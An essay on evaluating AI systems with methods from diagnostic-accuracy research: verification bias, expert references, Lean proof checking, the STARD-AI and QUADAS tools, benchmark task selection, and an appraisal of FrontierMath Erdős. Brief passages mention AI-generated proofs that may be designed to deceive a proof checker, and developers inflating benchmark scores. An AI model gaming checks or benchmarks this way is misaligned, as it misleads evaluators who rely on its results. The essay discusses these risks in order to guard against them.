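How many changes the engineers need to check depends on what they want to measure. To find the difference of 40 faults, they need to check only the 180 changes on which the AI and the panel disagreed, because a fault that both flagged adds one to each count. To find the ratio of the two counts, they also need to check the 120 changes that both flagged. To estimate absolute sensitivity, they also need to check a sample of the 700 that neither flagged. Checking only the disagreements is therefore sound for finding the difference, although discrepant analysis, which uses disagreements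 to estimate a single test's accuracy, is biased.

The engineers don't have to be perfect either. If they confirm only 80% of the real faults, regardless of who flagged them, the counts become 128 and 96 and the ratio is still 1.33. Bias towards the panel distorts the ratio much more. If the engineers accept every fault the panel flagged but reject half of those that only the AI flagged, the ratio falls to 1.08. If they reject three quarters, it falls to 0.96 and the panel looks better.

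Evaluators should therefore hide the source of each flag. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, the readers who settled disagreements could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's output. Even honest readers may favour a colleague's report or software they trust.

An AI that reviews better than the panel can't necessarily replace it. The panel found 20 faults that the AI missed, so a team that dropped the panel would miss them too. Using both would catch those 20 faults but add 40 more false alarms.

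### Knee X-rays with two expert references

When the only available references are expert opinions, the choice between them can determine the result. The knee X-ray study in the first section used a crossover design, in which each participant works both with and without the AI's help. Baltay and colleagues enrolled 68 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, and 51 of them completed both sessions, 28 days apart. The researchers randomly assigned each student to have the AI's help in either the first or the second session. In the AI session, students first recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer.

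As the first section explained, the AI's help clearly improved the students' accuracy when measured against the public repository's labels, but not when measured against the grades of three radiology readers. Those readers could classify only 27 of the 50 images. The changes students made after seeing the AI's prediction show where the apparent benefit came from.

| Images | Reference | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net gain |
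|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| 23 the panel found doubtful | Repository | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| 27 the panel could classify | Repository | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| 27 the panel could classify | Panel | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Most of the gain came from images that the panel couldn't classify as healthy or diseased. On those images, the AI moved students towards the repository's label, and nobody knows whether that was an improvement. Excluding them reduced the gain more than changing the labels on the other images did.

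The study also contains a small example of an AI being marked wrong for disagreeing with its reference. The AI called seven knees diseased that the repository labelled healthy, and the panel later judged three of those seven to be diseased. Students accepted the AI's verdict on those three images in 101 decisions, which counted as over-reliance under the repository's labels but as appropriate reliance under the panel's grades.

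These images don't support the first section's suggestion that the AI might have learned to miss disease from the repository's labels. The AI agreed with those labels on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with them, and on 82% of the others. But the researchers had picked the images to include a fixed mix of AI errors, so the study can't show what the AI's errors would normally look like.

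Baltay and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the panel's grades or the repository's labels are closer to the truth. The panel's members agreed only slightly on the full five-grade scale (kappa 0.18), and they graded disease as more severe on average than the repository did. The panel may have corrected the repository's mistakes or may just have been stricter. A side result also depended on the choice of reference. Extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels, but that association disappeared under the panel's grades.

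A third group of radiologists would add another opinion of the same kind. Later X-rays of the same knees might be a better way to settle the disagreement, because they could show which of the doubtful knees got worse. But a knee that got worse could still have been healthy on the day of the first X-ray.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a proof checker, which is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, can be a stronger reference than any human reader. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, traces the best-known one, Lean, to a project that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 for proving that software is correct. According to the blog, the mathematician Peter Scholze turned to formal proof to convince himself, whereas Tom Hales, also a mathematician, wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture,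 about the densest way to stack spheres, was right.

Scholze had proved a difficult theorem but still had what he called "some small lingering doubts". According to a presentation from the Lean (2026) project, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Human referees can't do that, because they have to follow an argument to judge it. Lean could check an AI's proof in the same way, even if no mathematician could follow it.

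Lean's guarantee comes from its kernel, the part of the program that accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several levels of checking beyond this. An accepted proof may rest on an earlier result that has the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. Listing the axioms the proof depends on exposes this, because a complete proof normally uses only three standard ones. Another tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again, to catch code that bypassed the kernel the first time.

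The strictest level is for proofs that may be designed to deceive the checker, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among them. Someone trustworthy states the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that theorem. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the isolation, as well as the person who stated the theorem to have stated the right one.

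In practice, the wording of the theorem is the weak point. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, includes a conjecture about every positive integer, taken from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The formal version covered all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and an AI disproved it using zero as the counterexample. The disproof was valid but didn't settle the original conjecture. The AI pointed this out in its summary, and one participant proposed a separate category for such cases, since neither "proved" nor "disproved" describes them.

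Checking a theorem's wording is much less work than checking its proof. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. Before the main proving work begins, a reviewing agent compares the formal version of each target theorem with the original statement, looking for changed hypotheses, definitions or conclusions. It can't edit anything, and it doesn't see the paper's proof. On two papers, the system proved seven target theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in all. A mathematician who wanted to rely on the results could read the seven statements and the definitions behind them, and let Lean check the proofs. Someone should read those statements and definitions because the reviewing agent is a language model and can misread a theorem.

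A proof checked in Lean is also more direct evidence for the theorem than for the written proof it was translated from, because the translator may fill gaps or repair mistakes, as Commelin's team did. An evaluator grading an AI's original prose proof should therefore check what changed during translation. A failed translation may mean that the proof is wrong, but it may also mean that the translator lacked the time or the necessary background results.

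Most fields have nothing comparable. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that even in mathematics, ordinary written proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Programmers can prove that code meets a formal specification, but somebody has to write the specification and can get it wrong, just as with a formal theorem. Nobody can write a formal statement of "this knee has early osteoarthritis" that a program could derive from an X-ray.

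### Whether anyone can show that an AI beats the experts

Some people argue that evaluators can show that an AI is better than experts by using outcomes, or tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. Forecasting supports this argument most clearly. Evaluators can score forecasts against what happened without relying on human forecasters' judgment, so they can show that an AI is more accurate than those forecasters on the same questions. Mathematics also supports the argument, because First Proof's referees could judge proofs that they hadn't found themselves, and Lean can check proofs that its users don't fully understand.

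The code comparison gives partial support. If the engineers can make a change crash, the change is faulty even if the panel thought it was fine. But they can only confirm faults they can trigger, so they might dismiss real faults flagged by a very capable AI as false alarms. Nor can they use this test to decide whether code is too untidy to merge, because untidiness isn't a fault they can trigger.

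In medicine, judging by outcomes often changes the question from diagnosis to prognosis. Troponin predicted deaths better than the stress scan did, but it was poor at detecting restricted blood flow, so a doctor choosing patients for an operation on their arteries might reasonably prefer the scan. Similarly, an AI that predicts survival better than doctors do is better at prognosis, but its diagnoses may still be worse.

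The opposing view is that a score above the experts' has no clear meaning when they are the only reference. The knee study is good evidence for this. If a new AI matched the panel's grades more often than a typical radiologist does, we couldn't tell from its score whether it was better at seeing disease or had learned to be as strict as those three readers.

Even so, "no clear meaning" goes too far. Suppose individual experts match the majority verdict of a separate panel 80% of the time and an AI matches it 90% of the time. The AI is then better than an individual expert at predicting what a panel would decide. This is quite possible for a system trained on many experts' labels, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. A hospital that would like a panel's opinion on every scan but can afford only one reader might find such a system very useful. But we can't tell from the 90% figure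 whether the AI or the panel is right in the other 10% of cases, and only those cases could show that the AI had surpassed the panel.

Experts may also be the only reference because nobody has paid for another one. An evaluator could first take a few dozen disagreements between the AI and the experts and look for evidence that neither has seen, such as a later scan, a tissue sample or an attempt to make the code fail. If there is none, new experts can compare the two verdicts and the reasons for each, without knowing which came from the AI. They may spot a decisive point that the panel missed but that is easy to confirm once raised. They may also just prefer the better-written argument, so if they can't confirm a verdict for themselves, the evaluator should still report the case as a disagreement rather than a win for either side.

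## Reporting an evaluation and judging someone else's

Most people who use an evaluation can't rerun it, so they have to judge it from what the evaluators published about the tasks, the system, the marking and any outputs that nobody marked. AI evaluators can adapt two tools that medical researchers use for diagnostic studies. Medical researchers use a reporting guideline to decide what to publish about a study, and an appraisal tool to judge whether someone else's study is likely to mislead them.

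### STARD-AI and QUADAS

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) builds on the STARD 2015 checklist and has 40 numbered items. Many apply to any diagnostic study, such as how researchers found the patients and how they handled missing results. Others matter especially for AI. Researchers should give the software's version number, describe who labelled the data and how experienced they were, and explain whether the dataset has the mix of cases expected in real use. They should also state whether they have kept the AI's outputs for others to audit.

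A checklist makes omissions easy to see, even though it can't force anyone to report anything. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for an AI that analyses sound, the researchers gave a location in the paper for most items but left blanks beside sample size, error analysis, registration, funding and the availability of data. They may have just overlooked those boxes, but readers can see what to ask them about.

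Reviewers can appraise a study with *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011), which divides it into four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. In each domain, they judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that the study's methods gave a wrong answer to its own question. In the first three, they also judge applicability, meaning whether the study's question is close enough to theirs. An evaluation of an AI that finds bugs in Python may have a low risk of bias but not apply to a team that writes in C.

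*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced this version in February 2026. The domains are now participants, index test, target condition and analysis, and reviewers judge each accuracy figure separately instead of the whole study. In the University of Bristol's outline of the tool, reviewers describe the ideal study for their question before they appraise any real studies. *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) is a protocol for developing a version specific to AI.

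AI evaluators should borrow the idea of an ideal study. The older domains are still convenient for them, though, because none of the new ones directly matches "flow and timing", and dates matter a great deal in AI.

| QUADAS-2 domain | Questions about an AI evaluation | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of cases | How did the evaluators choose the tasks, and did they fix the list before running any system? Do the tasks resemble the reader's? | They kept or dropped tasks according to how a system did on them |
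| Index test | Which version did they run, with what settings, tools, budget and number of attempts? | They name only a product, or report the best of several runs |
| Reference standard | Who or what decided whether an output was correct, and how often is that judgement wrong? | The markers knew which system wrote each output |
| Flow and timing | How many outputs did someone check, how did they choose them, and when did they run and check everything? | The total changes from one result to the next, or there is no date |

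### How the choice of tasks changes the score

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how difficult the cases are, which medical researchers call a spectrum effect. Suppose that 160 of the 200 faults in the code-review example are obvious and 40 are subtle. If the AI catches 90% of the obvious faults and 40% of the subtle ones, its overall sensitivity is 0.80, as before. Suppose also that 600 of the 800 sound changes are simple and 200 are complicated. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of the simple ones and 25% of the complicated ones, its overall specificity is 0.90, as before.

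| Cases in the evaluation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own mix | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Obvious faults and simple sound changes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Subtle faults and complicated sound changes | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The AI is the same in all three rows. Medical studies exaggerate accuracy in this way when researchers compare very ill patients with healthy volunteers and leave out the doubtful cases that doctors most need help with. The usual protection is to take every eligible patient over some period, or a random sample of them. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) followed STARD-AI and used every eligible prostate biopsy from a hospital in Erbil, Iraq, between mid-2013 and mid-2024, a total of 339 slides from 185 patients. Against one pathologist's readings, the most specific of three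 AI models had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 94.5%. But the researchers began by searching for reports that mentioned prostate cancer, so they may have missed some plainly benign biopsies.

Evaluators often choose tasks because AI systems fail on them, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This biases comparisons against the systems used to filter the tasks. If systems A and B each solve 80% of tasks and their failures are unrelated, a benchmark made only of tasks that A failed gives A zero and B 80%.

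Two evaluations of the same model in the same subject can therefore be almost impossible to reconcile unless readers know how the evaluators chose the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. A pre-release version of the same model scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems that nobody had solved.

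### The age and settings of the system

An AI model can be out of date before a paper about it appears. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, measured how common this is. It started with 112,303 records and used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding and other applied fields. It then used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when its researchers ran the test.

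The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume it took place 180 days before publication. If researchers ran their tests earlier than that, the audit compared their models with ones that didn't exist yet. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use a recent model, so this smaller figure may not represent the other papers.

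Papers often omitted settings too. Of 524 papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts (52.5%) stated conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations, and they stress that a result from an old model may still hold for newer ones. But a reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" can't tell whether the finding concerns a cheap model from two years earlier, tested without tools, so the abstract should name the model and the date.

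### From the benchmark to the people using the system

Even a current model with every setting disclosed may perform differently once people use it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. They changed one condition at a time to see what caused the drop in accuracy from the benchmark.

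| How people used the model | Correct diagnosis | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote one prompt with all the relevant information | 95% | |
| Patients wrote the prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients had a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users in the trial | 34% | 30 points |

Real users with the models did no better than users without them. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to what happens after the model answers, for instance when a user ignores good advice. A benchmark that contains only conversations can't measure that. But the 30 points are what was left over, so they include anything else that differed in the trial. Changing the conditions in a different order could also alter the size of the first two drops. Raman and colleagues don't expect the numbers to hold in other settings.

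They propose that benchmark builders publish a "BenchmarkCard" with factual answers to questions such as who wrote the examples and whether each contains all the necessary information. Someone considering the system then notes beside each answer whether the same is true in their own setting. For the benchmark above, a clinic would see that doctors wrote the prompts, whereas its own prompts would come from patients.

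### A diagram of what happened to every task

STARD-AI includes a flow diagram that shows how many cases entered a study and what happened to each. The diagram below uses the code-review figures from the section on partial checking and adds 40 changes on which the AI crashed.

```
              1,040 changes attempted
                         |
                         +---> 40 crashed, no verdict
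                         |
             1,000 changes with a verdict
                         |
           +-------------+-------------+
           |                           |
      240 flagged               760 not flagged
           |                           |
           +---> 24 unchecked          +---> 684 unchecked
           |                           |
      216 checked                 76 checked
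           |                           |
   144 faulty, 72 sound         4 faulty, 72 sound
```

With these numbers, a reader can see that the experts checked flagged changes much more often than unflagged ones, and can correct for it. The reader can also ask whether the AI crashed mainly on very large changes, because if it did, the results don't apply to those.

### An appraisal of FrontierMath Erdős

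In September 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed it partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had observed that people announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much human help the AI had.

Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, 652 of which were still open. He chose 65 that he considered difficult and important, and these became 68 conjectures stated in Lean. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and the comparator tool described in the previous section checked the result.

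GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money, and reported them separately.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | In the 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
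| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

The selection of cases has a low risk of bias because Bloom fixed the list in advance and the results cover all of it. The problems are not all independent, however. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea might solve several. Another problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. It appears as three conjectures because the answer could be five, six or seven. A model that found the answer could settle all three, which would raise its score by more than GPT-6 Astra's total score.

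The main flaw is that the evaluation undercounted the model's spending. GPT-6 Astra had no published price when the evaluation ran, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Its unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom disclosed this and counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real price, which is why a $405 disproof of problem 1 from the main run isn't in the score. They couldn't correct for the effect of the wrong budget display on the model. When the model had spent $300, the display showed about $140 remaining, and the model may have paced itself differently with an accurate figure.

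A pass is unusually strong evidence that a model has solved the problem, because a proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly correct if the Lean statement matches the original problem. An existing library supplied 50 of the statements, and AI drafted the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch was seeking more expert review. A failure is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem, because it may have found a correct argument but failed to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

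The three extra solutions show that a model may still be able to settle an unsolved conjecture. Models can prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false one isn't an impossible task. By contrast, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark required a specific mathematical object as the answer, and an estimated 10–40% of its problems had no such solution. A few of the 68 could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

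The difference between two solutions and none is weak evidence about how any particular pair of models compares. GPT-6 Astra seems to solve its two problems reliably, since it succeeded on every attempt, each time for under $300. But each rival tried each problem only once, and a model with an even chance of solving each would fail both a quarter of the time.

The 3% is also not an estimate of how often AI can solve open problems in mathematics generally, because Bloom picked hard problems from fields that he and Erdős liked. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems in its October release fully solved, which is about 6% of the roughly 4,000 it had tried. The 6% and 3% aren't comparable, because the problems, budgets and standard of proof differed. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders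 can't repeat most of the work.

Timing will become the hardest part of FrontierMath Erdős to handle. No solutions were known in August 2026, so models trained before then couldn't have memorised any. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This creates a selection problem, because removing the five that GPT-6 Astra solved leaves 63 on which its score is zero by construction, and almost any new success would make a later model look better. It would be fairer to run old and new models on a fresh set of problems that are still open. Evaluators may need fresh sets often, since *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved by AI or with its help within a few months.

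### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Clinical tests usually have only a few possible results, whereas an AI may write a proof or a program that is partly right. The rule evaluators use to turn that output into a verdict affects the score, as it did with First Proof's solutions that needed revision. Evaluators should write the rule before they see any outputs, and publish the outputs with their verdicts so that readers can apply a different rule.

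Medical researchers can also name the population their patients come from, such as everyone who came to a clinic with chest pain in one year. Most benchmark tasks are picked by someone rather than sampled from a population, so a confidence interval doesn't show how a system would do on other people's tasks. For GPT-6 Astra's two out of 68, the usual 95% interval is about 0.4% to 10%, but it would apply to a wider set of problems only if Bloom had drawn the 68 at random from that set.

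Some teams can use every task that arrived in a given month as the population. When that isn't possible, evaluators can report results by type of task. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of obvious and subtle faults, and the code reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. The reviewer's overall sensitivity is 0.65. A team whose own faults are 80% obvious can expect a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

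The most serious difference is that developers can train a system on a public benchmark, or on tasks very like it, whereas a tumour doesn't change because researchers have published a way to detect it. Developers can also inflate a score by testing several versions and reporting the best one. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system on 200 tasks, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 76% by luck, and will fall back to about 70% on new tasks.

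Evaluators can protect against this by keeping some tasks private, using them rarely and replacing them regularly. Developers should disclose how many versions they tried and whether the system could have seen the tasks in training. If a system does much worse on new tasks of the same difficulty, the score on the new tasks is more trustworthy.

### The cost of full reporting, and a minimum

A small team could reasonably object that 40 items are too many. Models change every few weeks, and a team that spends a month on paperwork will publish results about an older model, which makes the problem in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit worse. Some teams might not publish at all. People can also get used to filling in a long form without thinking about it.

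Most of the items, however, take little effort to report if the team records them during the run. The team already knows the model version, the date, the prompt and the number of crashes, but may be unable to recover them a year later. The work itself, such as having experts check unflagged outputs, takes much more effort, and a team that couldn't do it can write "not done". *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that guidelines make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. More complete reports let readers find the weak studies, though they don't make the studies any better.

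Gringras and Salahshoor propose a shorter checklist of 13 items, VERSIO-AI, which mainly covers the model and its settings. A small team also needs to cover the tasks and the marking. The list below would fit on one page and uses invented entries for the code reviewer.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and what counts as correct | To decide whether experts can skip unflagged changes. A change is faulty if an expert can make it fail. |
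| Tasks | All 1,040 changes submitted to one project from July to September 2026 |
| System and date | Exact model version, full prompt, reasoning on, no web access. Run on October 12, 2026. |
| Budget | One attempt per change, about $1 each |
| Marking | Two programmers, who didn't see the AI's verdicts |
| Numbers attempted and checked | 40 crashed. Programmers checked 216 of 240 flagged changes and 76 of 760 others, all chosen at random. |
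| Result | Sensitivity 0.80 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.91) and positive predictive value 0.67 (0.65 to 0.69), corrected for unchecked changes |
| Possible exposure in training | The project is public, but every change is newer than the model's training cutoff |
| Versions tried | Three prompts, compared on changes from June |
| Funding and interests | The project paid for the evaluation and has no link to the model's developer |
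| Not done | Nobody examined the 40 crashes or tested the AI on another project |
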